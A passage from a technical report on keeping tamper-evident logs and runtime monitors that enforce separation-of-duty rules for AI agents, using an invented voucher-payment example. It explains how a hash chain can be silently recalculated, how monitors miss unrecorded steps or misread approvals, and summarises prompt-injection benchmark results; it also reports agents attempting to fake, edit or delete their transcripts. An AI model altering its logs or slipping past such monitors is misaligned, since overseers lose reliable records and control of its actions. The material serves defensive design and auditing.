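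Aider's hash chain verified on all 28 runs, so it flagged none of the falsehoods. Dai and colleagues also logged the traffic between aider and the model from outside aider. They compared the two logs in both directions and found all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions, with no false alarms on 28 unaltered aider logs.

The hash chain scored zero because it protects whatever the software writes, whether true or false. The outside log's score is more informative, but the test used simple falsehoods in one program. In a later, harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules in advance, then ran three harnesses with a different company's model and altered 66 of the resulting logs. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and reported no inventions in 84 unaltered logs. All the tasks involved writing software and lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not apply to an accounts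 department.

One of the two missed alterations was in the result of an agent's last tool call. The harness never sends that result back to the model, so a log of traffic with the model does not contain it. If an agent's last action is to pay a voucher, the organisation therefore needs the payment system or the gateway to record whether the payment succeeded.

The experiment also revealed unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, another coding agent, failed to record 37 of the 412 tool calls its model requested, across 19 of 28 runs. In most cases, the model had sent several calls at once or included an argument that SWE-agent does not accept. SWE-agent refused the calls and recorded neither the request nor the refusal. A refused call changes nothing, so gaps like these would not let Tom pay his own voucher, but they could hide repeated attempts by his agent to do so, which an auditor would want to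 know about.

Reading a log more carefully does little to show whether it is faithful. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether aider's logs were faithful. One model flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful logs. The other flagged 8 of 14 and 11 of 14, so neither could tell the two kinds apart.

### How missing entries affect different rules

Voucher 101 may be paid only if the party responsible for the payment never prepared the voucher and somebody has already approved it. A missing record of preparation can let a forbidden payment through, while a missing record of approval can block a permitted one.

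Let L(Tom, 101) be the steps by Tom that appear in the log. If the log may have missing entries but no false ones, then L(Tom, 101) ⊆ D(Tom, 101). The first rule allows the payment if *prepare* ∉ L(Tom, 101). Like the test in Ammann and Sandhu's commands, this checks that a step is absent, so the only error a missing entry can cause is that the monitor allows a step it should refuse. The second rule requires an approval to be in the log, so a missing entry can only lead to a wrongful refusal.

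| Missing entry | Next request | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Tom prepared the voucher | Tom's agent asks to pay it | Allows a payment it should refuse |
| Dick approved the voucher | Harry's agent asks to pay it | Refuses a payment it should allow |
| Somebody amended the voucher after the approval | Harry's agent asks to pay it | Allows a payment it should refuse |

False entries cause the opposite errors to missing ones. An invented approval lets an agent pay a voucher nobody approved, while a false record that Harry prepared a valid voucher stops his agent from paying it. An organisation with a limited budget should therefore concentrate on preventing omitted preparations or amendments and invented approvals.

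When a call times out, the payment system may have carried out the operation without returning a result. If the monitor writes one entry before each call and another afterwards, it can find the calls with no recorded result. The cautious approach is to count such a call as done when a rule requires that someone has never done the operation, and as not done when a rule requires that someone has already done it. If agent 3's attempt to prepare voucher 101 timed out, Tom's agents cannot pay that voucher until somebody has checked what happened. This approach will sometimes block legitimate work.

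An auditor can prove that Tom both prepared and paid voucher 101 from two authentic entries, even if the rest of the log is missing. Proving that nobody did this to any voucher requires complete records of both steps, and proving that a payment had no approval requires a complete record of approvals. Zhao includes an invented case in which a server's approval log was lost during a storage migration. The lack of a surviving approval doesn't prove a violation, so the right answer for the email in that case is "undecidable".

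### How common are such logs?

The best available survey suggests that most agent software does not keep a log suitable for these rules. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 publicly available projects, 67 of them open source, and fixed the list on 23 March 2026. Their audit features were as follows:

| Audit feature | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| No audit trail | 40% |
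| Basic text logs | 35% |
| Structured records with details such as user, time and operation | 20% |
| Tamper-evident audit trail | 5% |

Only the last two groups, about a quarter of the projects, seem likely to record even the basic fields that a separation rule needs. Wei did not report whether these projects used stable object identifiers or tied approvals to content, so the share that could support the voucher rules may be much smaller.

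Wei found the projects through keyword searches, references in other papers, widely discussed examples and links from projects already on the list. Most had at least about 500 lines of code. AI agents helped search the code under a fixed procedure, and human researchers made the final judgments. The researchers also rechecked 15 projects and initially agreed on 94% of the fields. The method is reasonable, but the sample doesn't cover every project, and the researchers could read only part of the code in large projects. The percentages are approximate, since 5% of 70 projects would be 3.5.

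Dai and colleagues applied a stricter test to sixteen frameworks for coding agents. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks had an append-only log, and the other thirteen had nothing similar. An AI model made these judgments from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. A hash chain that a harness calculates over its own log does not pass this test, though it can count as tamper-evident in Wei's survey.

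Both studies examined what the software provides, not how organisations use it. A company that runs one of these agents behind its own payment gateway could have a much better record than the agent's software keeps.

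## How tamper-evident logs work and what they cost

Even a complete log can mislead a monitor if somebody alters it first. If Tom has prepared voucher 101 and wants to pay it too, he only needs to replace his name in one entry. AI agents may also have reasons to alter records. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation in which the research organisations METR and Redwood Research documented attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the agents' transcripts.

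A log is tamper-evident if someone who checks it can detect any change, deletion or reordering of its entries. Such a log does not prevent tampering. Most designs rely on hashes, which change whenever the data does. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that have the same hash under SHA-256, a common hash function.

### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both its content and the hash of the previous entry. If *c*ᵢ is the content of entry *i* and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then:

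*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *c*ᵢ)

Here is a short log. The four-character hashes are invented, since a real SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters to write out.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tom prepares 101 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Dick approves 101 | 7c1e | b902 |
| 3 | Harry prepares 102 | b902 | 4d6a |

To verify the chain, software recalculates each entry's own hash and checks that the "previous hash" in each entry matches the hash of the entry before it.

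Suppose Tom changes the name in entry 1 to Harry, so that the monitor will let him pay voucher 101. The software recalculates the hash of entry 1 and gets e358 instead of the stored 7c1e, so the check fails at entry 1. Tom could replace the stored hash with e358. Entry 1 would then pass, but the check would fail at entry 2, which still gives 7c1e as the previous hash. If he corrected that as well, entry 2's own stored hash would be wrong.

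However, if Tom controls the whole log, he can continue to the end and recalculate everything:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harry prepares 101 | 0000 | e358 |
| 2 | Dick approves 101 | e358 | 05cb |
| 3 | Harry prepares 102 | 05cb | 91f0 |

Every check now passes, because calculating a hash requires no secret. But the last hash has changed from 4d6a to 91f0. If an auditor has kept a copy of 4d6a where Tom cannot reach it, comparing the two values exposes the rewrite. Depositing a copy with an outside party is called anchoring. The copied hash is enough to detect a change to any entry up to that point, but it cannot show which entry changed or what the entry used to contain. To find that out, the organisation needs a backup of the log.

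Anchoring can also expose an operator who keeps two versions of a log, showing the manager one that names Tom and the auditor one that names Harry. Each version is a valid chain, so neither reader would find a fault alone, but the last hashes of the two versions differ.

The method is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites, later used a related structure at the scale of the internet.

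### Proving that one entry is in the log

To prove from a hash chain that Dick approved voucher 101, an organisation has to give the auditor every later entry as well, so that the auditor can recalculate the last hash. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash remains, called the root. With four entries, whose hashes are L1 to L4, the calculation is:

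```
A    = H(L1 ‖ L2)
B    = H(L3 ‖ L4)
root = H(A ‖ B)
```

Suppose Dick's approval is entry 2 and the auditor already has an anchored copy of the root. The organisation sends the auditor entry 2, L1 and B. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get L2, combines it with L1 to get A, combines A with B and compares the result with the root. If they match, the auditor has confirmed that the entry was in the log without reading any other entry.

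A proof of inclusion shows that an entry is in the log, and it grows by only one hash each time the log doubles in size. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries. A similar proof of consistency shows that an older log is the unchanged beginning of a newer one.

Proofs of inclusion are less useful for the other half of the voucher rule, which requires showing that an entry is absent. They can show that Dick approved voucher 101, but not that Tom never prepared it. A tree sorted by voucher number could help, because proofs for two neighbouring entries would show that no entry lies between them. Zhang's tree is ordered by time, so an auditor would have to look through the log.

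### What signatures add

A digital signature shows who wrote a record, which hashes alone do not, as long as only the signer has the private key that produces it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the monitor signs the latest hash, Tom cannot sign a rewritten chain without stealing the monitor's key. If Dick signs each approval with his own key, even the operator of the log cannot forge one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) recommends a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action.

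Seyedkazemi Ardebili combines a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log to protect the record of an agent's whole run, but warns that a key holder can still sign a false record that no later check would detect.

Shared keys provide weaker evidence than signatures. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) authenticates each user's message with an HMAC, a code that the user and the gateway both calculate from the same secret key. This is faster than a signature, but the gateway's operator could forge the code, so it would not convince an outsider who distrusted the operator.

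To create a trusted timestamp, a separate authority signs a hash together with the time. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system that timestamps the Merkle roots of batches of log entries. The paper claims that an auditor can then verify completeness without trusting the operator, though this can apply only to actions that the system recorded.

### Four systems for AI agents

Common tools for tracing agents do not offer this protection. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven of them in June 2026 and found none that made stored traces tamper-evident. Several new systems do:

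- aiAuthZ is a gateway on a separate computer that allows or refuses agents' tool calls and logs every decision.
- Agent Flight Recorder logs tool calls and anchors them on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain.
- AuditWeave, which Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, describes, is a small Python library that records the evidence behind a conclusion so that an auditor can trace it.
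- PunkGo is Zhang's "sovereignty kernel", a program that records what agents do on a person's own computer. Zhang argues that people have a "right to history", meaning a complete and verifiable record of those actions.

| System | Structure | Outside anchor | Designed to withstand | Does not withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | Hash chain | Optional, from an exported last hash | A deceived or hostile agent | Takeover of the gateway's computer |
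| Agent Flight Recorder | Hash chain and a Merkle tree for each batch | Public blockchain | Later changes by someone who takes over the agent's computer | False entries written after the takeover |
| AuditWeave | Hash chain | None yet | Changes to stored entries | Someone who recalculates the whole chain |
| PunkGo | Merkle tree | None yet, but it can export signed roots | Agents without administrator rights | Anyone with administrator rights |

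Enforcing the voucher rule depends heavily on whether Tom administers the computer that holds the log. PunkGo protects a user from the user's agents, but it doesn't protect a company from the user. If Tom ran it on his own machine, he could stop the program and rebuild the tree without his name. PunkGo also leaves refused actions out of its log by default.

The tests of tampering mostly confirm that the mathematics works. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and verification caught every change. But removing the last entry from a simple hash chain leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so probably either no trial removed the last entry or the software had a record of how many entries there should be.

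Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this case by trying each kind of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those to the last event. Adding Merkle trees detected all twenty, but the software built a tree after every 100 events, so the last event was already in one. In a log of 10,050 events, the last 50 would not yet have been in a tree. Only the setup with anchoring detected a second version of the log, and it did so in all ten cases.

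### What the measurements mean

The four systems report times for different things. A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second.

| System | What was timed | Result | Baseline | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | One decision, including two database writes | 6–30 µs | None without the log | Hardware not stated |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Recording one event (median) | 47.6 µs | 20.3 µs for a plain JSON text log | Apple M-series computer, 16 GB of memory, Python 3.11 |
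| AuditWeave | Recording one event | 22.42 µs | 0.24 µs to add an item to a Python list | One core of a 2.8 GHz Xeon-class processor, Python 3.12 |
| PunkGo | One whole action (medians for four types) | 665–1,274 µs | None without the log | Intel Core i7-14700K, 64 GB of memory, solid-state drive, Windows 11 |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems by speed because they cover different work. Zhang timed both checking an action and saving it to a database, and found that storage took most of the time. Kodathala's figure also includes rule evaluation. It is surprisingly short for two database writes, so it may not include waiting for a disk.

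AuditWeave takes 22.42 µs to record an event, about 93 times as long as the 0.24 µs baseline. The ratio is this large because the baseline does almost nothing, since Python only adds an item to a list in memory. At AuditWeave's speed, one core can record about 44,600 events a second if it does nothing else, and an agent that makes one tool call a second would use about 0.002% of that core's time. With 100,000 events in the log, the time rose to 38.90 µs per event, which still allows about 25,700 events a second.

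Agent Flight Recorder's full system takes about 27 µs longer than the plain log. The abstract says that it "adds" about 48 µs, but this is the total time. Storage rises from 272 to 512 bytes per event, so the invented organisation with 6 million log entries would need about 3.1 GB instead of 1.6 GB. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and the software had to sign a blockchain transaction. A production system could send that transaction in the background.

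For a busy organisation, queues may matter more than hashing. Each entry in a chain needs the previous entry's hash, so a single chain must add entries one at a time, and extra processor cores do not help much. PunkGo also commits actions one at a time, and it managed about 390 to 450 a second. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric's central service with 314 machines in ten regions. It lost no records, but it never handled more than 61.6 requests a second, and the slowest 1% took at least 26.8 seconds. The cause was queueing inside the server's processes. The test used records of agents' runs rather than single events, so its rate is not comparable with AuditWeave's.

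Verifying the log also takes time. AuditWeave checked 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds. At the same rate, 6 million entries would take about 73 seconds, which is too long to repeat before every payment. A monitor could instead verify the whole chain at startup and then check only new entries.

A valid chain does not protect the monitor's decision state. Suppose the monitor keeps D(Tom, 101) in a separate table, and Tom changes the bit for "prepare" from 1 to 0. The log still passes every check, but the monitor lets him pay. The monitor should therefore keep this table where nobody else can write to it, and regularly compare it with a copy rebuilt from the verified log.

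### The delay before anchoring

Agent Flight Recorder anchors one hash per batch, because a blockchain charges for each transaction. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation needed for 100 transactions on a test network, then estimated the cost of anchoring 100,000 events at one event a second:

| Events per batch | Time covered by a batch | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
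|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The estimates assume fixed fees and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency, so actual costs could be very different. Many organisations would not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already agree on one.

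Suppose the last anchor was at 10:00:00 and Tom prepares voucher 101 five seconds later. An attacker who takes over the log's computer at 10:00:30 can replace Tom's name and recalculate the chain. At 10:01:40, the system anchors the false version, and the anchor protects it from then on.

If the attacker can change only the stored log, the monitor can detect the change before the next anchor by keeping the latest hash in its own memory. An attacker who controls the monitor can make it allow the payment even if the log is anchored. Anchoring mainly helps people who check the log later, or a monitor that has restarted and lost its memory.

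Brömme suggests anchoring routine events in batches and important ones, such as approvals and external tool calls, immediately. For large payments, the monitor could also wait until the system has anchored the preparation and the approval. A 100-second wait hardly matters if a voucher takes two days, but it would be long if three agents could finish the work in five seconds. Somebody also has to watch for late anchors, because a dishonest operator could delay one to gain time to alter the log.

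An anchor shows only that a record existed by a certain time. Brömme points out that when several agents anchor records in parallel, the order on the blockchain may differ from the order in which the agents did the work. The log therefore needs its own sequence numbers.

### How long to keep the records

A monitor needs an object's history for as long as anyone could still take a step that depends on it. For a voucher, this usually means until payment, or longer if somebody could reopen it. For an account, it may mean decades. If Dick opened an account nine years ago and isn't allowed to close it, the monitor still needs his name today. Deleting every entry after five years would let him close the account without any sign of a problem. The fields that the rules use are safe to delete only once the object is finished, however old the entry is.

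The arguments of a call, such as a payee's bank details, can often be deleted much sooner. Kodathala's aiAuthZ calculates each row's hash from the previous hash, the sequence number and the row's main fields, which include a hash of the content but not the encrypted content itself (the payload). When the retention period ends, the software clears the payload, marks the row as redacted and adds an entry to the chain that records the redaction. The chain still verifies because the data used to calculate the old row's hash has not changed.

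Clearing the payload could cause a problem for the voucher rule, because aiAuthZ encrypts the arguments of tool calls. If the voucher number appears only in those arguments, it would probably be lost too. The log would still show that Tom prepared something, but not what. An organisation could avoid this by copying the voucher number into a field that is not cleared.

The remaining hash may also reveal what the organisation tried to erase. Somebody who knows that a voucher paid Acme could try every plausible amount until one produced the same hash. To prevent this, the organisation can add a random value to the payload before hashing it, and later erase that value with the payload.

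Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each payload with its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. The software derives these keys from a key for the whole batch, so to erase one event, the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key. Otherwise, the software could derive the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies privacy law, which may also treat the remaining details as personal data.

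The European Union's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 (reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require cryptographic tamper evidence.

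These duties do not apply yet. In February 2026, Zhang expected the high-risk requirements to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An agent that only pays suppliers' vouchers is probably not high-risk, but accounting laws in many countries require companies to keep the vouchers for several years.

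## Checking the history before each tool call

A complete, tamper-evident log lets an auditor discover that Tom paid his own voucher, but by then the money has gone. To prevent the payment, the monitor has to check the history before the payment tool runs. Suppose agent 8 asks to issue the payment on voucher 101. The monitor takes nine steps:

1. Authenticate the caller. The monitor confirms that the request comes from agent 8 and looks up its responsible party, Tom.
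2. Resolve the object. It translates whatever name the call uses, such as a database row number, into voucher 101.
3. Lock the voucher, so that any other request about it has to wait.
4. Read the decision state, which shows who has taken which steps on voucher 101.
5. Test the rule. If Tom prepared the voucher, the monitor logs a refusal, releases the lock and stops.
6. Record that Tom has begun to issue the payment.
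7. Run the payment tool.
8. Record whether the payment succeeded, failed or has an unknown outcome.
9. Release the lock.

The lock covers one voucher, so agents can still work on others. A rule that pools several objects, such as an order and the cheque that pays for it, needs a lock on each. The monitor should always take these locks in the same sequence. Otherwise one request could lock the order and wait for the cheque while another locks the cheque and waits for the order, and neither would finish.

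Holding the lock until the end is simple, but it is slow if the tool takes several minutes. The monitor can instead release the lock after step 6, as long as later checks consider the "begun" record. Harry's agent would then see that a payment on voucher 101 was already under way and could not start a second one. The rules would also have to stop people from amending the voucher during the payment, because the lock would no longer prevent it.

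### Two requests at once

In Simon and Zurko's purchasing example, two different people must approve each order. Suppose Tom is an approver, and agents 3 and 8 both ask to approve order 55 for him at the same moment. A monitor without a lock could handle the requests like this:

| Moment | Agent 3's request | Agent 8's request | Recorded approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monitor finds no approval by Tom and allows it | | None |
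| 2 | | The monitor finds no approval by Tom and allows it | None |
| 3 | The tool runs and the monitor records the approval | | Tom |
| 4 | | The tool runs and the monitor records the approval | Tom, Tom |

Both checks were correct for the history at the time, but order 55 now has two approvals from the same person. This can happen whenever the history changes between reading it and adding to it. A lock prevents that, and so does a database that reads and adds in one indivisible operation, such as "add an approval of order 55 by Tom unless there already is one". The database must look for Tom's name rather than the agent's.

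Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a policy engine that uses separate functions to check and record calls. The first checks a proposed call without changing the engine's state, and the second records the call after the tool has returned its result. This works if the agent makes one call at a time. If the surrounding software ran several calls in parallel, two could pass the check before the engine had recorded either, so the developer would need to add a lock.

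### When a tool times out

The "begun" record serves the same purpose as the first of Ammann and Sandhu's two commands for each step. LeanGuard, the system Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues present in *LEANGUARD* (2026), writes a similar reservation to its history before it runs a tool. An operation that may happen only once becomes unavailable as soon as the reservation exists. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place, along with any budget it used, and LeanGuard does not retry the call automatically.

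If the payment system doesn't respond to agent 8's replacement, which works for Harry, the monitor can release the lock on voucher 101. But it must keep the "begun" record, or another agent could pay the supplier again. The monitor should then query the payment system for the outcome. This is easiest if every request has its own number, which the payment system can use to look up the request and to detect repeats so that it doesn't pay twice. If the payment system can't provide the outcome, a person has to check. A monitor crash during a call also leaves a "begun" record with no outcome, so the monitor should look for such records after a restart.

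### Waiting or risking a stale history

Suppose Tom creates order 55 in the purchasing system and, one second later, asks the payment system to authorise the cheque. If the purchasing system sends its records across every five seconds, the payment system's copy may not yet show that Tom created the order. The monitor can fetch the latest records from the purchasing system before deciding, but this slows down every decision and stops all payments whenever the connection fails. It can instead rely on the existing copy, but then it might let Tom pay for his own order. While the connection is down, no design can guarantee both a prompt decision and a current history.

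The monitor does not have to wait for every kind of record, though. A stale copy of the log is missing the latest entries, so again it mainly affects rules that someone must never have done something. An hour-old record of Dick's approval is enough if nobody can withdraw an approval and the monitor has up-to-date records of amendments. An organisation might also accept the risk for small payments and check them afterwards, or send every request about a purchase to a single monitor that keeps the purchase's whole history.

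*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, FORGE, that keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link from each event to any later event it may have influenced. FORGE decides a request only after its policy engine has received all the events that could have influenced that request.

This suits rules about where information came from, but it may not be enough for separation of duty. If agent 3 prepared voucher 101 and agent 8 never received anything from agent 3, the graph may contain no path from the preparation to agent 8's request. FORGE could then decide before the record of the preparation arrived. To enforce the voucher rule, it would need to wait for the record of every event on the voucher, whether or not the event had influenced agent 8.

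### Three ways to write the voucher rule

The rule is that whoever issues the payment on a voucher must never have prepared that voucher. In past-time first-order temporal logic, it looks like this:

□ ∀*p* ∀*v*. issue(*p*, *v*) → ¬◆ prepare(*p*, *v*)

Here *p* is a responsible party and *v* is a voucher. □ means "at every moment", ∀ means "for every", and ◆ means "at some moment up to now". The logic is first-order because it has variables for parties and vouchers. Because ◆ covers only moments up to now, the monitor can decide each request immediately, and later events cannot change the decision.

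A monitor usually searches for violations, which match the formula issue(*p*, *v*) ∧ ◆ prepare(*p*, *v*). Suppose Tom has prepared voucher 101. The formula matches with *p* = Tom and *v* = 101 if he asks to issue the payment, but nothing matches if Harry asks.

The condition about amendments needs the operator S, for "since":

issue(*p*, *v*) → (¬∃*r*. amend(*r*, *v*)) S (∃*q*. approve(*q*, *v*))

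This allows the payment only if somebody has approved the voucher and nobody has amended it since.

Datalog, a language for querying databases, expresses the same rule by deriving new facts from recorded ones. A rule for FORGE might be:

```
Deny(a) :- Issue(a, p, v), Before(e, a), Prepare(e, p, v).
```

The monitor denies request *a* if it would issue the payment on voucher *v* for party *p*, and *p* prepared *v* in an earlier event *e*. Using the letter *p* in both conditions means that the party must be the same.

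The third method describes the whole sequence of permitted calls as a pattern. In Sapien's notation, a pattern for one voucher could be:

```
prepare(voucher=101)@first
  . approve(voucher=101)
  . issue(voucher=101, caller=PREDICATE(is_someone_else))

def is_someone_else(name):
    return name != first.args["caller"]
```

The dots put the calls in order, and `@first` stores the details of the preparation, including the caller's name. When an agent asks to issue the payment, the function compares that call's caller with the stored one. The software around the agent has to fill in the responsible party's name as the caller, because an agent that filled it in itself could write "Harry". Like Sandhu's expressions, the pattern rejects any call it does not include, such as a correction to the voucher.

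### How the recent systems work

LeanGuard uses temporal logic, with operators that can check the previous event, whether something has ever happened, or whether a condition has held since some earlier event. A rule can apply these operators only to events that share a principal or a resource, which is what the voucher rule needs. LeanGuard also treats missing or malformed data as an error and denies the call, so a damaged record is not taken as proof that Tom never prepared the voucher. This does not help if nobody wrote a record.

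FORGE passes its recorded events to Soufflé, a Datalog engine, along with facts about the caller and the requested action. Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so FORGE cannot catch an unrecorded preparation either.

Sapien uses a language model to write a new policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The model is not given emails or web pages at this stage, so instructions hidden in them cannot change the initial policy. Sapien then turns the policy into an automaton. If a user asks the agent to forward an invoice and answer Bob's question, both jobs start with a search of the inbox, so the first search could belong to either one. Sapien keeps track of both possibilities and drops one when a later call rules it out.

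Each of these policies covers a single task. If agent 3 prepared the voucher in yesterday's task, a policy for today's payment would not contain that call. Session-based dynamic separation has the same weakness.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) handles commands whose effects are hard to predict from their text, such as the script `pay.sh` in the earlier example. It runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, traces the command's system calls, and holds back its network requests. It keeps the file changes and sends the requests only if the policy permits them.

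Tether's decision state consists of a label for each file, the agent's privilege level and a label for what the agent has read. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive file over it, and then repeats the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy changed the report's label from public to sensitive. In Tether's tests, these labels recorded how sensitive each file was but not who had changed it. Tether also cannot closely follow what happens inside a database, although it can block a command that contacts one. An organisation could therefore use it to catch a script that tried to pay vouchers through the database, but probably not to work out which vouchers the script would pay.

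### What their tests measured

Most of the tests used either simulated customer service, in which an agent has to follow a company's rules, or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. AgentDojo is a widely used prompt injection benchmark. Toolathlon has longer tasks and more than 600 tools.

| System | Test | Violations | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
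| LeanGuard | 278 customer-service tasks with five models | At least 33 forbidden calls changed data without LeanGuard, and none did with it | Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% |
| FORGE | 164 customer-service tasks with three models | Blocked calls that broke the Datalog rules | Task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airlines and from 86.3% to 87.4% for shops |
| FORGE | AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Completion of harmless tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
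| Sapien | AgentDojo, 949 attacks, with four models | Policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks | Agents completed 1–5 fewer of the 97 tasks |
| Sapien | Toolathlon, 212 attacks, with one model | Policies ruled out 64.6% of attacks | Task success stayed within 4% of that of an unrestricted agent |
| Tether | Two sets of recorded coding tasks | Blocked all attacks within its scope | Flagged 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs |

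The zero for LeanGuard mainly confirms that the software works, because any monitor that every call passes through will stop every call it denies. The effect on legitimate work is more informative, and the small fall in success rate with LeanGuard was not statistically significant. When LeanGuard refused calls without giving a reason, the success rate was lower, at 68.9%.

Strict rules can stop agents from completing harmless tasks, as LeanGuard's results on a second benchmark show. Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because those tasks required changes. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, the success rate on those tasks stayed at about 75%.

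Sapien's security test was harder than the others'. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent, and checked whether the policy allowed any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. A list of permitted tools ruled out 82.7–86.8% of the AgentDojo attacks but only 32.4% of those on Toolathlon. So tracking history helped mostly when the attack used the same tools as the task, as when Tom misuses the payment tool.

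The checks are fast. FORGE's median decision in the customer-service tests took less than a millisecond. Sapien's ordinary checks also took less than a millisecond, although intercepting and logging a call on Toolathlon added roughly 15 to 45 milliseconds. Sapien is slow when it writes a policy, which takes 43–100 seconds per AgentDojo task and an average of 148 seconds on Toolathlon. An accounts department could avoid this delay by writing its voucher rule once.

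None of these results shows that a monitor can keep two duties apart. The rules mainly concerned the order of calls, the source of information and each agent's permissions. Some involved a second party. For example, LeanGuard required the customer to confirm certain changes. But the customer and the agent had fixed roles, so the tests did not cover a person who took one step and then tried to take another through a second agent.

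LeanGuard's second set of policies came closer, requiring somebody else to review the exact content before an agent publishes it or places an order. But Sankar and colleagues issued no reviews in their experiments, so they tested only what happens when a review is missing. In another test, FORGE stopped all unauthorised access to data from the US drug regulator by a group of agents that assess the side effects of medicines. This tested who may use a tool, which ordinary permissions can already control.

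### The replay study

The figure of 29.3% for harmless runs that Shah and Kathrotia quote comes from Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They replayed recorded runs from existing benchmarks through MonPoly, an established monitor for temporal logic, without running any agents themselves. This let them apply different rules to the same behaviour, but it could not show how an agent would react to a refusal.

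The main data came from AgentDojo runs with the model GPT-4o and no other defence. These included 6,680 runs with an attempted attack, which succeeded in 1,931 of them, and 123 harmless runs. Another 483 attacks came from STAC, a benchmark in which a series of innocent-looking calls ends in a harmful one.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before one type of risky action: deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing the settings of a system or device. Software sorted tool calls into these types by looking for keywords in the tools' names, such as "delete" or "transfer", and recognised approvals in the same way.

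| Recorded runs | Runs the rules flagged |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, harmful final steps | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule flagged a call before the final harmful one, and in another 17.7% it flagged only the harmful call. A monitor that checked each call before it ran could have stopped both kinds of attack, though the agent might then have tried something else.

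These rules raise too many false alarms to be used for blocking calls. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, 1,000 runs would produce about 7 correct alarms and 290 false ones. Banking was the worst area, with alarms on 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs. A banking agent has to move money, and the AgentDojo records contained no approvals, so the monitor flagged nearly every transfer. A list of risky keywords would have given the same results without temporal logic.

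The keyword "ack", meant to match acknowledgements, also caused a mistake. At first, the software counted any tool name containing those letters as an approval, so adding a user to the Slack messaging service switched off the rules for the rest of the run. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a problem with tools that only read data, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. A similar mistake in an accounts department could let an agent pay a voucher that nobody had approved.

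### Rules that use more of the history

Rules that depended on the details of earlier calls were more precise. In one banking example, an agent reads an email, looks up past transactions and sends money. An attack can contain the same three calls as a harmless run, but the harmless payment goes to someone who appears in the past transactions, while the attacker's account number appears only in the email. Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that flagged a transfer only if the payee was new. It raised alarms on 24.0% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44.0% when all transfers without an approval were flagged, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

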